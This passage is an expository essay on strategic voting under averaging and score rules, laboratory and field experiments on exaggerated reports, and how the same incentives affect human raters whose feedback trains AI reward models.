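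*Strategic approval voting in a large electorate* (Laslier, 2006) derives a similar pattern instead of assuming it. In Laslier's model, each vote has a small, independent chance of going unrecorded (the "Florida tremble", named after the disputed 2000 US presidential election). He proves that when the electorate is large enough and no two options have equal expected totals, three-way ties are negligibly likely compared with two-way ties. Each option's most likely tie is then with the expected winner or, for the winner itself, with the runner-up.

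The voter therefore approves of every option they prefer to the expected winner, and approves of the expected winner only if they prefer it to its main rival. They don't need to estimate any probabilities, and it doesn't matter how strongly they prefer one option to another.

Laslier's rule never leads a voter to approve of an option while rejecting one they like better. The linearity argument alone allows such votes. The blog post describes a voter who ranks four options p, q, r and s, in that order, and is almost sure that the top two will be either p and q or r and s. This voter should give 1 to p and r and 0 to q and s. In Laslier's model such beliefs cannot be right, because r's most likely tie is always with the expected winner, not with another option near the bottom.

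The ordering condition is the most disputed of the assumptions. Durand and colleagues use a model in which the number of voters is random, and they find a class of equilibria that violate the condition. In these, the most serious race is between the options with the highest and the lowest expected totals. This can happen when many people approve of both leading options, because the two totals then rise and fall together and the gap between them is less likely to close by chance. A voter who expects such a race should still use only 0 and 1, but may approve a different set of options.

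### Why small groups are different

In a small group, a single ballot can be as large as the gaps between the options' totals, so its effect is no longer proportional to its scores. *Strategy in Range Voting and COAF voting systems* (Smith, 2005), which favours range voting, gives an example. A voter values A at 10, B at 5 and C at 0, but does not know whether the others' totals for A, B and C are (1, 1.1, 1) or (0, 1.1, 1.2).

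| Ballot | Winner in the first case | Winner in the second case | Average value if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | A | C | 5 |
| 1, 1, 0 | B | B | 5 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | A | B | 7.5 |

B must get less than 0.9 from this voter to stay behind A in the first case, and more than 0.1 to beat C in the second. Any score between these limits gives the best result in both cases, which no ballot made up of only 0s and 1s can do.

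The middle score helps only because the voter is unsure of the others' totals. Smith proves that a voter who knows every other vote can always do as well with endpoint scores, by giving 1 to the best option that can still win and to everything they like better, and 0 to the rest. In the example, 0.5 also happens to be the honest score for B. In another of Smith's examples, with three voters, the voter's honest score for the middle option is 0.83, but the best score in his simulations is about 0.58.

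Núñez and Laslier give an equilibrium with seven voters who can award 0, 1 or 2 points. Two of them value the three options at 0, 6 and 1. Another voter gives the second option 0, 1 or 2 points with equal probability. If ties are settled by lot, each of the two voters gets an expected value of 1.11 by giving 2 points to the second option and 1 to the third. Giving the third option 0 or 2 points instead yields exactly 1, so the middle score is strictly better.

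Middle scores may still matter little for the outcome. An earlier working paper on the same theorem, *Overstating*, reports that even with few voters, a wider range of scores does not significantly change the set of possible winners.

### Which option wins

Strategic scoring can change the winner because, unlike honest scoring, it doesn't take account of how strongly people feel. Suppose 60% of a large electorate value A at 10, B at 9 and C at 0, while the other 40% value B at 10, A at 1 and C at 0. With honest scores, B wins with an average of 9.4 to A's 6.4. But voters in the larger group will lower B to 0 if they think a tie between A and B is more than nine times as likely as one between B and C, which they will if nobody expects C to come close. If everyone votes strategically, A wins with an average of 6 to B's 4.

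As under the mean rule, the result depends on how many people hold each preference, not how strongly they hold it. Here that favours the Condorcet winner, the option that would beat each of the others in a two-way majority vote. Durand and colleagues simulated elections in which part of the electorate revised its approval ballots after each of a series of polls. When there was a Condorcet winner, it won 99.96% of the time, compared with 66.1% when voters could name only one candidate. This is only indirect evidence about strategic score voting, because their model of ties differs from the one in the equivalence theorem. They also drew the preferences at random instead of taking them from real elections.

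If only some voters are strategic, the honest ones lose influence. Suppose 60% value A at 10 and B at 6, the other 40% value B at 10 and A at 6, and everyone values C at 0. If everyone is honest, A wins by 84 to 76 per 10 voters. If the smaller group gives A a score of 0 while the larger group stays honest, B wins by 76 to 60, although most people prefer A and A has the higher total value. The blog post regards this as the main fault of range voting, since the strategy is obvious and nothing makes honesty easier. It makes an exception for groups in which everyone wants the result to reflect the group's preferences, such as some academic panels. Real voters use the middle of a grading scale far more than the theory predicts.

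### Direction and beliefs

Under the mean rule, a person in a large group only needs to know which way they want to pull the result. When the scores are used to pick a winner, raising an option's score helps the voter if they prefer it to its close rival and hurts them if they prefer the rival, so they also need beliefs about which options are close in score.

A voter who misjudges the race may give B a 0 and so help C win. An honest 0.6 would have hurt B less, so voters who distrust their own guess have a reason to avoid 0 and 1. But if that distrust means they think several ties are possible, the probabilities they assign to those ties already reflect it, and in a large electorate the best score is still 0 or 1.

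Both kinds of reasoning matter when people score answers from an AI system. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes an evaluator who thinks an answer deserves a 3 but expects two others to each give it a 6. This evaluator may report a lower score to offset theirs. If the lowest possible score is 1, reporting it reduces the average from 5 to 4.33, which is closer to the evaluator's view. If the average itself matters, for instance because it determines how strongly developers train a system towards that answer, lowering the score always helps.

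Suppose the developers add up the scores and keep only the answer with the highest total. A rival answer has 14 points. With an honest score, the first answer gets 15 points and wins, but with a score of 1 it gets 13 and loses. If the evaluator thinks the rival deserves a 5, they gain by lowering the score. If they think it deserves a 2, lowering the score replaces a poor answer with a worse one. If the rival has only 10 points, the first answer wins either way.

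Unlike the mean rule, choosing a winner can also turn a small change in the scores into a large change in the outcome. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) examines two methods for training one AI system on feedback from people with differing preferences and shows that neither is strategyproof. For one of them, it proves that a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, leave the group with almost none of the benefit that the best system would have provided. The proof doesn't show how often such losses would occur.

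Raters usually see only a few answers, and they may not know which of them are close competitors or whether the developers will use the scores as numbers or to pick a winner. They still have an incentive to exaggerate. A rater in a large group who thinks all ties are equally likely does best by giving the top score to every answer they consider better than average and the bottom score to the rest.

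## Experiments and real cases of averaged votes

The theory predicts that people who care only about the group result and can see how to influence it will report an endpoint of the scale. Economists have tested this in the laboratory by paying each participant more the closer the result comes to the ideal point assigned to them.

Renault and Trannoy credit Marchese and Montefiori with the first such experiment on the mean rule. Participants voted on the quantity of a public good, and the group received the average of their votes. Existing models made different predictions about how much people would distort their votes. An earlier version of the study, *Mean voting rule and strategical behavior* (Marchese and Montefiori, 2005), also considered the role of voters' information and compared the mean with the median.

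The result fell between the honest and the strategic predictions, and later writers have interpreted it differently. Renault and Trannoy stress the lack of strong misreporting, while Puppe and Rollmann cite the experiment as consistent with their own finding that people vote for extremes when the best strategy is easy to see.

### Groups of five in the laboratory

Puppe and Rollmann ran their experiment in 2015 at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology with 120 participants, most of them students. Groups of five divided 100 units of money among three projects. Half the groups used the mean rule, and the other half used a version of the median rule that takes the median for each project and rescales the three medians to add up to 100. Each group voted in 24 rounds. In 15 rounds people knew only their own ideal division, and in the other nine they also saw everyone else's.

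Participants earned 13.98 euros on average, including 5 euros for turning up. In each round, they earned 2 euros if the result exactly matched their ideal division, and the payment fell steeply as the result moved away from it.

Most people stood to gain very little by exaggerating. In one of the four sets of ideal divisions, a participant wanted 10, 65 and 25 units for the three projects. Their best report gave all 100 units to the second project. If the other four were playing their equilibrium strategies, this raised the participant's payment from about 17 cents to about 18. Three others in the group also stood to gain only one or two cents. The fifth wanted 20, 20 and 60, and could get exactly that by giving everything to the third project, which raised their payment from 48 cents to 2 euros.

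Despite these small gains, only about 6% of reports under the mean rule were honest. When people didn't know the others' ideal divisions, the honest share fell from 21% in the first round with a given division to 2% in the fifth. About 36% of all reports matched the equilibrium strategy exactly, and 49% came within 10% of it. Equilibrium play was more common when people could see everyone's ideal divisions. *Voting over Resource Allocation*, Rollmann's doctoral thesis covering two laboratory experiments, also found that strategic voting became more frequent with repetition and information.

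People did much worse when the best report was not the endpoint nearest their own ideal division. In another of the four sets, everybody wanted the third project to get between 55 and 70 of the 100 units. If all five had given it everything, it would have received 100, more than anyone wanted. In the equilibrium that Puppe and Rollmann considered the most natural, the two people who want 55 units for this project give it nothing, and each puts all 100 units into a different one of the other two projects. Only 11% of reports in this set matched the equilibrium strategies.

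However, 28% of the reports in the same set, and 47% across all four sets, were best responses to the previous round's result. A participant can work out that response from the last result and their own last report, without knowing what anyone else wants. Many people therefore reacted sensibly to the previous result, even when their reports were far from equilibrium.

### Proportional representation

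Averaging can also model elections. Under proportional representation, parties win seats in proportion to their votes. If every party in parliament influences policy according to its size, policy is roughly the average of the parties' positions, weighted by their votes. Suppose three parties stand at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on a left-right scale and win 30%, 50% and 20% of the vote. Policy is then at 0.49. A voter whose ideal policy is 0.6 is closest to the party at 0.5, but voting for it hardly moves policy, while a vote for the party at 0.9 pulls policy to the right, toward 0.6.

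In 2007, De Sinopoli and Iannantuoni found the same two camps as Gerber and Ortuno-Ortin, one at each end of the scale, in a model with a finite number of voters. An election under proportional representation can therefore end with only two parties. This contradicts the French political scientist Maurice Duverger, who argued in 1954 that proportional systems favour many parties. His argument assumes that people vote for their favourite party.

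In *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible* (2018), De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues tested the model with 168 students at the University of Milano-Bicocca. In each session, 21 people received positions on a scale from 0 to 20. Each chose a number, and the result was the average of these numbers. They earned 20 points minus the distance between the result and their position. A session lasted 25 rounds, and participants earned about 13 euros on average. The instructions mentioned neither voting nor parties. Half the participants knew that each number from 0 to 20 was exactly one person's position, while the other half did not know how the positions were spread.

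When each number belongs to one person, honest reports average 10. In equilibrium, everyone below 10 reports 0, everyone above 10 reports 20, and the person at 10 reports 10, so the average is also 10. The experiment's results were close to 10, but both honest and strategic groups would have produced that.

The individual reports are more informative. De Sinopoli and colleagues left out the people at 0, 10 and 20, whose honest and strategic reports are the same. Among participants who knew how the positions were spread, 44% of the remaining reports were at the endpoint the theory predicts, 9% were honest, and nearly half were neither. Knowing the spread made little difference to these shares.

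People near the ends of the scale, at positions 1 to 3 and 17 to 19, chose the predicted endpoint 58% of the time, compared with 23% for those near the centre, at 8, 9, 11 and 12. Yet the people near the centre had more to gain from it. If everyone else plays the equilibrium strategy, a person at 9 earns an extra 0.43 points by reporting 0 instead of 9, while a person at 2 earns an extra 0.10 by reporting 0 instead of 2.

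One possible explanation is that people dislike reporting a number far from the one they were given. The person at 2 needs only a small exaggeration to reach the endpoint and may get there by rounding, so some reports near the ends that look strategic may not be. Differences in expectations don't explain the pattern. In the first five rounds, De Sinopoli and colleagues asked participants to guess the average of the others' reports, and the guesses did not seem to depend on position. A substantial share of people who expected an average of 10 still reported a number near the centre, and some reported the wrong endpoint.

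### Learning from the result

In those first five rounds, participants received a new position each time and did not see the results. Only about a quarter of their reports were strategic. They then kept the same position for five rounds and saw the result after each one. They repeated this with a second and a third position. The table shows the share of strategic reports among people who did not know how the positions were spread.

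| Position | First two rounds | Last two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 51% |
| Second | 39% | 60% |
| Third | 46% | 58% |

The share of strategic reports rose while people kept a position, then fell when they received a new one. De Sinopoli and colleagues conclude that these participants were finding a good report for a particular position and had not fully learned the general principle. Among people who knew the spread, the fall was not statistically significant. In the last five rounds, when positions changed every round but people still saw the results, strategic reports were somewhat less common than in the previous five, though the evidence is weak.

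The participants were also unusually well prepared. Most studied economics, and 38% had taken a course in game theory, which made them more likely to report an endpoint. Women reported endpoints less often than men. De Sinopoli and colleagues suggest that this may reflect different attitudes to lying, but their experiment did not test that explanation.

### Misreporting with nothing to gain

In *Polls, coalition signals and strategic voting*, Meffert and Gschwend ran an experiment during two real election campaigns under proportional representation, varying the polls and the signals about possible coalitions that participants saw. They found support for the theory of strategic voting only among a small number of voters. Other factors explained most votes for a party other than the voter's favourite, and they warn against treating all such votes as strategic.

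De Sinopoli and colleagues also ran their averaging experiment with 84 new participants and the median rule in place of the mean. Nobody could gain by misreporting under the median rule, yet only 20% of reports were honest, compared with 9% under the mean rule. The share of honest reports under the median rule did not increase with experience. In Puppe and Rollmann's experiment, 19% of reports under the median rule were honest.

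Most of the dishonest reports did not hurt the people who made them, because most reports can change without moving the median. Puppe and Rollmann found that 60% of reports under their version of the rule were best responses if the others were honest, though most of those reports were dishonest. In a questionnaire, some participants said they had misreported to irritate the others.

These results conflict with the idea of partial honesty, because most participants under the median rule could have told the truth without losing anything. They also contrast with the die-roll experiments, where people were reluctant to lie. One likely reason is that choosing a number in an abstract game may not feel like lying, even if an experimenter has assigned the participant a different number. Laboratory studies of averaging therefore probably understate how much people would mind misreporting on a form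 that asks what they really want.

Misreporting also hurt the group. Puppe and Rollmann chose participants' ideal divisions so that both rules had the same main equilibrium result, but participants earned an average of 39 cents a round under the median rule and 33 cents under the mean rule. When people make mistakes, as they did in most rounds, a rule in which every report affects the result can do more damage than it would in equilibrium.

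### A vote on a real donation

Puppe and Rollmann (2022), in *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, repeated the comparison outside the laboratory. In July 2017 they invited 510 students, in 30 groups of 17, to divide a donation of 100 euros per group between a campus bike workshop and a campus garden. Half of the groups used the mean rule and half the median rule. Voters were not paid and had only one vote each. Turnout was 74 under the mean rule and 66 under the median rule.

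A typical group therefore had only about five voters, as in the laboratory. Under the mean rule, one person could move the result by about 20 euros.

Puppe and Rollmann found no significant difference between the two rules in the average vote, the spread of votes or the overall distribution. They had assigned people to the rules at random, so voters under both should have had similar ideal points. If voters under the mean rule had exaggerated, their votes should have been more spread out than votes under the other rule. The most common vote gave the full 100 euros to the workshop, but many people voted for a split close to 70 and 30 or 30 and 70.

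Extreme votes were about as common under the median rule, where people had little reason to exaggerate, so they are not evidence of strategy. Some students may simply have wanted all the money to go to the workshop.

Puppe and Rollmann also asked people whether they had voted for their true preference. Only five of the 74 voters under the mean rule said they hadn't, compared with six of the 66 under the median rule. Of the five, two gave the best response to the result they expected, and another two came very close. So a few people understood the incentive and acted on it. Others may have done so without admitting it, but the comparison of the two distributions doesn't depend on their answers. A sample of 140 is too small to rule out slight exaggeration, but it is large enough to rule out the near-total use of endpoints that the theory predicts.

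A belief that their votes would have no effect does not explain why people held back. By Puppe and Rollmann's classification, 81% of voters under the mean rule overestimated their influence on the result. On average, voters expected about nine people in their group to take part, so they should have thought one vote could move the result by around 10 euros.

The two experiments differed in several other ways. In the laboratory, participants were given an ideal division and earned money only by getting the result close to it. The campus voters had to form their own opinions, and they may have cared what the other students wanted. One voter told Puppe and Rollmann that neither project seemed better for the community, but voted to give the workshop more because they would probably never use the garden. It isn't clear whether this voter's ideal was the equal split or the division they voted for.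 The campus voters also had no earlier results to learn from, but that cannot fully explain the difference, because only 21% of reports were honest in the first round of the laboratory experiment.

### Taxes that people can direct

Taxes provide examples with much larger groups. In 2011, Renault and Trannoy described a French training tax under which firms paid 0.5% of their payroll and could choose which schools, universities or training programmes received it. The tax raised about 2 billion euros and provided 22% of the budget of ESSEC, a leading business school. Firms could support as many institutions as they liked, but typically chose only one.

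Renault and Trannoy see this as consistent with their theory. A firm with a payroll of 1 million euros paid 5,000 euros, or one part in 400,000 of the total. If such a firm wanted a particular division of the national training budget, its best choice would be to give everything to the institution it thought was most underfunded.

There are simpler explanations, though. Renault and Trannoy note that small firms were particularly likely to support only one institution. The theory predicts almost the same behaviour from large firms, because even a firm with a payroll of 1 billion euros would have paid only one part in 400 of the total. Paperwork explains the difference better, since dividing 5,000 euros among ten schools may not be worth the effort. A firm may also care only about the school from which it recruits, so giving everything to that school may be an honest report. To tell these explanations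 apart, a researcher would need to know how firms wanted the whole budget divided.

Other earmarked taxes provide even less evidence. Italy and Portugal had arrangements similar to the Spanish one, and households in the Canadian provinces of Ontario and Saskatchewan could choose whether their property taxes went to public or Catholic schools. Renault and Trannoy point out that some of these systems allow only a few fixed choices. A household that must choose one school system has to report an endpoint, even if it would prefer to divide the money.

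Elections under proportional representation are also hard to interpret, because nobody assigns voters their ideal points. De Sinopoli and colleagues mention Austria and Ireland as countries with proportional representation and relatively few parties, but a country can have few parties for many reasons. They also cite a 2005 study by Kedar among the empirical work showing that people vote tactically in proportional systems too. The average is also only a rough model of a parliament, since a vote for the most extreme party may not move policy at all if a coalition governs without it.

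### From small groups to millions

The two laboratory studies and the campus vote used groups of different sizes, but size doesn't explain the differences between their results.

| Study | People in a group | Honest reports, mean rule | Honest reports, median rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Sinopoli and colleagues, laboratory | 21 | 9% | 20% |
| Puppe and Rollmann, laboratory | 5 | 6% | 19% |
| Puppe and Rollmann, campus vote | about 5 voters | 93% (by their own account) | 91% (by their own account) |

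The campus figures come from a survey, so they are not directly comparable with the others. Still, the results of two studies with about five voters per group differ far more than those of the two laboratory studies, one of which had four times as many people per group. Whether people see the task as a game or as a question about what they want seems to matter more than the weight of each person's vote, at least for groups of these sizes.

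None of these groups comes close to a million people. Neither laboratory study varied group size while keeping everything else the same, so the results can't show how quickly exaggeration declines as a person's weight shrinks.

The gain from exaggerating was already small in the laboratory, however. In the experiment with 21 people, a participant at position 5 who reported 0 earned 15 points instead of 14.76 if the others played their equilibrium strategies, a gain of less than 2%. Many people still exaggerated, perhaps because they were following a simple rule, such as pushing the result towards their own position, without calculating the gain. People who follow such a rule would have no reason to stop in a group of a million, where the same exaggeration would gain them about 0.000005 points.

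If they were weighing the gain from exaggerating against some discomfort, they would stop long before the group reached that size. The campus vote suggests that this discomfort, or some other motive for honesty, can outweigh the gain even when each person has much more influence on the result.

Learning might also work differently in a large group. With 21 people, a participant who switches from 10 to 0 lowers the average by almost half a point and may notice the change. In a group of a million, people can't learn from the effect of their own report, but they can still respond to the previous result, as many of Puppe and Rollmann's participants did.

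Laboratory participants also decided alone. In a large group, a political party or campaign can tell thousands of supporters to report an endpoint, so the supporters don't need to work out the strategy themselves.

With practice, 50% to 60% of reports in De Sinopoli and colleagues' experiment were at the predicted endpoint. In the earlier example where most people wanted low values, exaggeration by a random half of the population raised the result from 0.333 to 0.365. If only about 7% exaggerated, the rate the campus voters reported, the result would rise to about 0.339.

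## Fitting a reward model as a form of averaging

The participants in those experiments knew that an average would decide the result. People who rate an AI system's answers usually see no average, but the usual ways of fitting a reward model involve averaging, so the incentive to exaggerate can carry over.

### Numerical ratings

Suppose 100 raters score the same answer from 0 to 1, and the developers want the single number R that best predicts these scores. The usual measure of error is the squared difference, so they choose R to minimise the sum of (R − rating)² over all the raters. The derivative of this sum is 2 × (100 × R − the sum of the ratings), which is zero only when R is the mean rating. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove more generally that if a reward model can give each answer any score, least-squares fitting gives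 every answer the average of the values that different raters place on it.

Each rater therefore has a weight of 1/100, and the earlier formula applies. A rater who thinks the answer deserves 0.6, and expects the others to average 0.5, does best by reporting 1.

The ideal point here is the score the rater thinks the answer deserves. But raters may care more about what the AI system does after training than about that score. A rater who wants the system to give more answers like this one gains from any increase in the answer's fitted score, so they should report 1 even if the average is already 0.6.

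### Answers that share features

Developers rarely have 100 ratings of the same answer. Each answer usually has one or a few, so the reward model has to generalise from answers with similar features. A rating therefore also affects the scores of answers the rater never saw.

Linear regression is the simplest example. Suppose four raters each score a different answer, and the answers are 100, 200, 300 and 400 words long. The developers fit a straight line that predicts the score from the length. The fitted score of the shortest answer works out as

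0.7 × its own rating + 0.4 × the 200-word rating + 0.1 × the 300-word rating − 0.2 × the 400-word rating

This is still a weighted sum, and the weights still add up to 1, but one of them is negative. If the rater of the longest answer raises their rating from 0.5 to 1, the line tilts, so the longest answer's fitted score rises by 0.35 and the shortest answer's falls by 0.1. Statisticians call the full table of these weights the hat matrix.

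A rating's weight in the fitted score of its own answer is 0.7 for answers at either end of the line and 0.3 for those in the middle. In least-squares regression, the average of these weights is always the number of adjustable quantities (here two, the slope and the intercept) divided by the number of ratings, n. A rating of an unusual answer can therefore have a weight much larger than 1/n. In a neural network, the fitted scores are not an exact weighted sum of the ratings, but a small change in one rating has a roughly proportional effect on the scores.

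*The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression* (Hossain and Shah, 2020) works out what happens when the people who supply the numbers are strategic. It mentions the clothing retailer Zara, which predicted demand at each shop partly from figures the shops supplied. When popular items are scarce, a store manager has a reason to inflate the figure. In the model, everyone can see the features, each person reports a number between 0 and 1, and each wants the fitted value at their own data point to be as close as possible to their true number.

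The equilibrium has the same pattern as under the mean rule, except that each person responds to the fitted value at their own data point. All equilibria produce the same fitted line. Hossain and Shah prove this for least squares and a wide class of related methods, including those with a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. When the group set a single dial, at most one person with a distinct ideal point could get exactly what they wanted. A straight line can pass through any two points at different lengths, so two people can usually get exactly what they want, and a model with more adjustable numbers can satisfy more people exactly.

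Exaggeration can make the fit much worse in relative terms. Suppose nine people have an ideal point of 1 and a tenth has 0.9. The honest mean is 0.99, but the tenth person can bring the result down to 0.9 by reporting 0. The total squared distance between the result and the ideal points then rises from 0.009 to 0.09. Hossain and Shah show that the ratio of the loss under exaggeration to the honest loss can grow in proportion to the size of the group for a single number, and has no upper limit for regression.

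That last result is less serious than it sounds. In the example, two people with nearly identical features report opposite endpoints, which tilts the line away from everyone else. If the two are a tenth of the scale apart, the total squared error rises 101-fold, but only from about 0.00006 to 0.006. Moving them closer together increases the ratio, but both errors shrink towards zero.

Their simulations give a better idea of typical losses. In one experiment, the average squared error rose by 27% when 10% of the people were strategic and doubled when everyone was. In another, the effect was smaller. The relative loss generally increased with the number of features and fell quickly as the number of people grew.

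People in this model care only about the fitted value at their own data point. A rater of AI answers may instead want the system to become more formal in all its answers, not just the ones they rated. Li and colleagues proved their result for someone who always prefers a higher number, but it also covers aims like this one, where a person wants the average to go as far as possible in some direction.

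Suppose raters could report directly how much weight each feature should get. If each weight had its own cap, a rater with this aim would push every weight to its cap, positive or negative, so a feature they barely cared about would count as much as their main concern. If the cap instead applied to the square root of the sum of the squared weights, they would keep the weights in their true proportions and exaggerate only their overall size.

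### Pairwise comparisons

When raters choose between two answers, the Bradley–Terry model turns the gap between the fitted scores into a probability:

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = score of A − score of B

Let p be the share of raters who chose A. The developers pick the gap that makes the observed choices as likely as possible, which means minimising

−p × log(chance of choosing A) − (1 − p) × log(chance of choosing B)

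The derivative with respect to the gap is the predicted chance of choosing A minus p. The best fit therefore predicts exactly the share that the developers observed, and the fitted gap is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). If a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as 0, p is the mean of the choices. The log-odds formula only puts this mean on a different scale, where a higher p always gives a higher gap. One rater among 100 still moves p by 0.01.

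With more than two answers, the fit matches totals. For each answer, the sum of its predicted chances of beating every other answer equals the sum of the shares in which it really beat them. The predictions for individual pairs can be wrong as long as these totals agree. (Developers often add a small penalty on large scores, without which an answer that won every comparison would get an infinite score. The penalty pulls all the scores slightly towards zero.)

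A rater can only report 0 or 1, so every choice is already at an endpoint, but raters can still exaggerate by choosing more consistently than their preferences imply. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone with a mild preference for A, a score gap of 0.2, chooses A only 55% of the time. Someone who always chooses A appears to have an enormous preference for it.

A rater can exaggerate in this way without lying. If the question is which answer is better and the rater thinks A is slightly better, then "A" is a true answer every time. Reluctance to lie may hold people back on a numerical scale, but it gives little protection here. A conscientious rater with no strategic aim might also choose A every time, in which case consistency was never a good measure of how strongly a rater prefers an answer.

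### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose 60 raters mildly prefer A and choose it 55% of the time, while 40 strongly prefer B and choose it 95% of the time. On average 33 of the first group and 2 of the second choose A, so p is 0.35 and the fitted gap is −0.62, in favour of B. If everyone always chooses their favourite, p is 0.60 and the gap becomes +0.41, in favour of A.

| Who always chooses their favourite | Share choosing A | Fitted gap |
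|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 35% | −0.62 |
| Only the 40 who prefer B | 33% | −0.71 |
| Only the 60 who prefer A | 62% | +0.49 |
| Everyone | 60% | +0.41 |

The majority has far more room to exaggerate. Its members can raise their share of choices for A by 45 percentage points, whereas the minority can lower theirs by only 5. Only 34 of the 60 majority members need to exaggerate fully to reverse the result if everyone else chooses as before.

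Even without exaggeration, the fit understates how strongly the minority feels. A 55% choice probability corresponds to a gap of 0.2 and a 95% probability to a gap of 2.9, so the 100 individual gaps average −1.06, well below the fitted gap of −0.62. This happens because the developers average the choices before converting them to a gap, and a strong preference can't push a choice probability above 100%.

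How far this changes the AI system depends on the penalty for drifting from its starting version. With the usual form of penalty, a system that began by giving A and B equally often ends up with log-odds of A over B equal to the fitted gap divided by the strength of the penalty. At a strength of 1, if everyone exaggerates, the frequency of A rises from 35% to 60%. At a strength of 0.1, it rises from 0.2% to 98%. The frequency changes gradually with the gap when the penalty is strong, but when the penalty is weak, the system almost always gives whichever answer has the higher fitted reward.

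If the share of raters choosing A sets how often the system gives A, some raters may have a reason to choose the answer they like less. Suppose 60 of 100 raters want the system to give A 55% of the time and the other 40 want 5%. If all 60 choose A and the 40 choose B, the system gives A 60% of the time, which is more than anyone wants. In equilibrium, five of the 60 choose B, and the system gives A 55% of the time.

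Developers do not always keep the vote shares. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes reward models trained to predict the majority label, after items with a lot of rater disagreement are filtered out or given less weight. In the example, the majority label would be B if nobody exaggerated and A if everybody did, and the label would not show that either vote was fairly close. A group that expected to lose could also try to create enough disagreement to have the comparison thrown out.

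### Differences that the data leave out

Pooled comparisons rarely include information about the people who made them. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed. They prove that when there is hidden context, standard fitting ranks answers by Borda count, a voting method that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

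The theorem assumes unlimited data and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs. The proof uses the fact that, in the fitted model, each answer's predicted total wins equal its actual total. Predicted wins rise with an answer's score, so an answer that won more comparisons in total must receive a higher score.

They also show that an answer's Borda count is the average, over raters, of the share of answers each rater places below it, counting ties as half. Each rater again contributes a number between 0 and 1, with a weight of 1/n. How much a rater prefers one answer to another affects the count only through how many other answers the rater places between them.

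The following example comes from one of their proofs. The table shows how much three groups of raters value three answers.

| Share of raters | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

If everyone chooses the answer they value more, 60% choose X over Y, 60% choose X over Z, and 90% choose Y over Z. X has by far the highest average value and wins both of its comparisons, yet Y gets the highest fitted score because its shares add up to 1.3, compared with 1.2 for X. Without a penalty on large scores, the fitted scores are about 1.17 for Y, 1.03 for X and 0 for Z. The reward model therefore predicts that only 46% of raters prefer X to Y, when 60% do.

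The largest group can put X ahead of Y by misreporting. Its members value Y only slightly more than Z, so they lose little by reversing that label. Y falls below X once slightly more than a tenth of all raters, or about one in six members of this group, choose Z over Y. Unlike always choosing a mild favourite, this requires a false answer. Whoever decides which answers to compare also has influence, since X would have won easily if Z had not been on the list.

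Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that incentives to misreport under the Borda count were already well known in social choice theory. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats raters as strategic once they understand how developers combine their labels. It suggests replacing Borda-like averaging with rules that are harder to manipulate, such as those that always elect a Condorcet winner when one exists. In the example, the Condorcet winner is X, so the largest group would have no need to lie. With other preferences, raters could still gain by misreporting under such a rule, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to it.

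Even honest choices may not lead to the average of what people value. Suppose everyone values one answer at 0, while half the raters value another at 3 and half at −1. The choices split evenly. They also split evenly if the two halves value the second answer at 1 and −3, although its average value is then −1 instead of 1. No method that uses only such comparisons can tell these cases apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues find that the fitted scores do put the answers in the same order as their average values when raters' disagreements are independent and follow the same pattern for every answer.

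They also tested whether a real reward model ends up between conflicting groups of raters. They used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic of conversations, each with two possible final answers. In half of the comparisons, raters had chosen the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. They then tested the reward models on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a system into giving harmful answers.

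A reward model trained only on the helpfulness choices scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of these prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness choices and 25% for one trained on both. The experiment shows that a reward model fitted to pooled choices can produce a compromise that matches neither set of instructions. It is not evidence of strategic behaviour, because these raters were following different instructions.

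As a remedy, the researchers propose a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each answer. When they judged answers by a score near the bottom of that spread, one version of the model reduced the 25% to 13%, with only a small loss of accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons. But this method gives the most influence to whoever likes an answer least, so raters who want to block an answer would probably have a stronger reason to exaggerate their dislike.

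### What one rater can do

Another approach is to fit a separate reward model for each rater and then combine them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* analyses a method that adds up the raters' feature weights and trains the system to give the answers with the highest total score. Suppose one rater cares only about detail and another only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. Answer A has 0.5 of each feature, while answer B has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. If both raters choose honestly, A wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first rater chooses as if warmth had a weight of −1, the warmth weights cancel and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5.

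The paper's worst case is more drastic. In a version with 11 raters, each rater's weight vector can have a length of at most 1. Ten raters care only about accuracy, and each gives it a weight of 0.1. The eleventh cares only about mentions of a certain product and gives them a weight of 1. Answer A is almost perfectly accurate and has no other merit. Answer B is useless except for a trace of the product, worth 0.01 to the eleventh rater, and is full of bullet points, which nobody cares about.

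With honest reports, A wins by about 1 to 0.01. The eleventh rater can't change this by pushing for the product, because B contains so little of it. But if they always choose the answer with more bullet points, the fit gives them a weight of up to 1 on that feature. In the paper's construction, B has slightly more bullet points than A has accuracy, so B narrowly wins and the total benefit to the group falls from about 1 to 0.01.

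The lie works partly because the other ten raters are indifferent to bullet points, so their choices do nothing to cancel it. It also requires their preferences to be so mild that their weights add up to no more than one person's maximum, because averaging divides every rater's weight by 11 and so doesn't reduce the eleventh rater's influence relative to theirs. If each of the ten had a weight of 1 on accuracy, A would win by about 10 to 1. They could protect themselves by exaggerating too, so the single rater has this power only as long as the others are honest.

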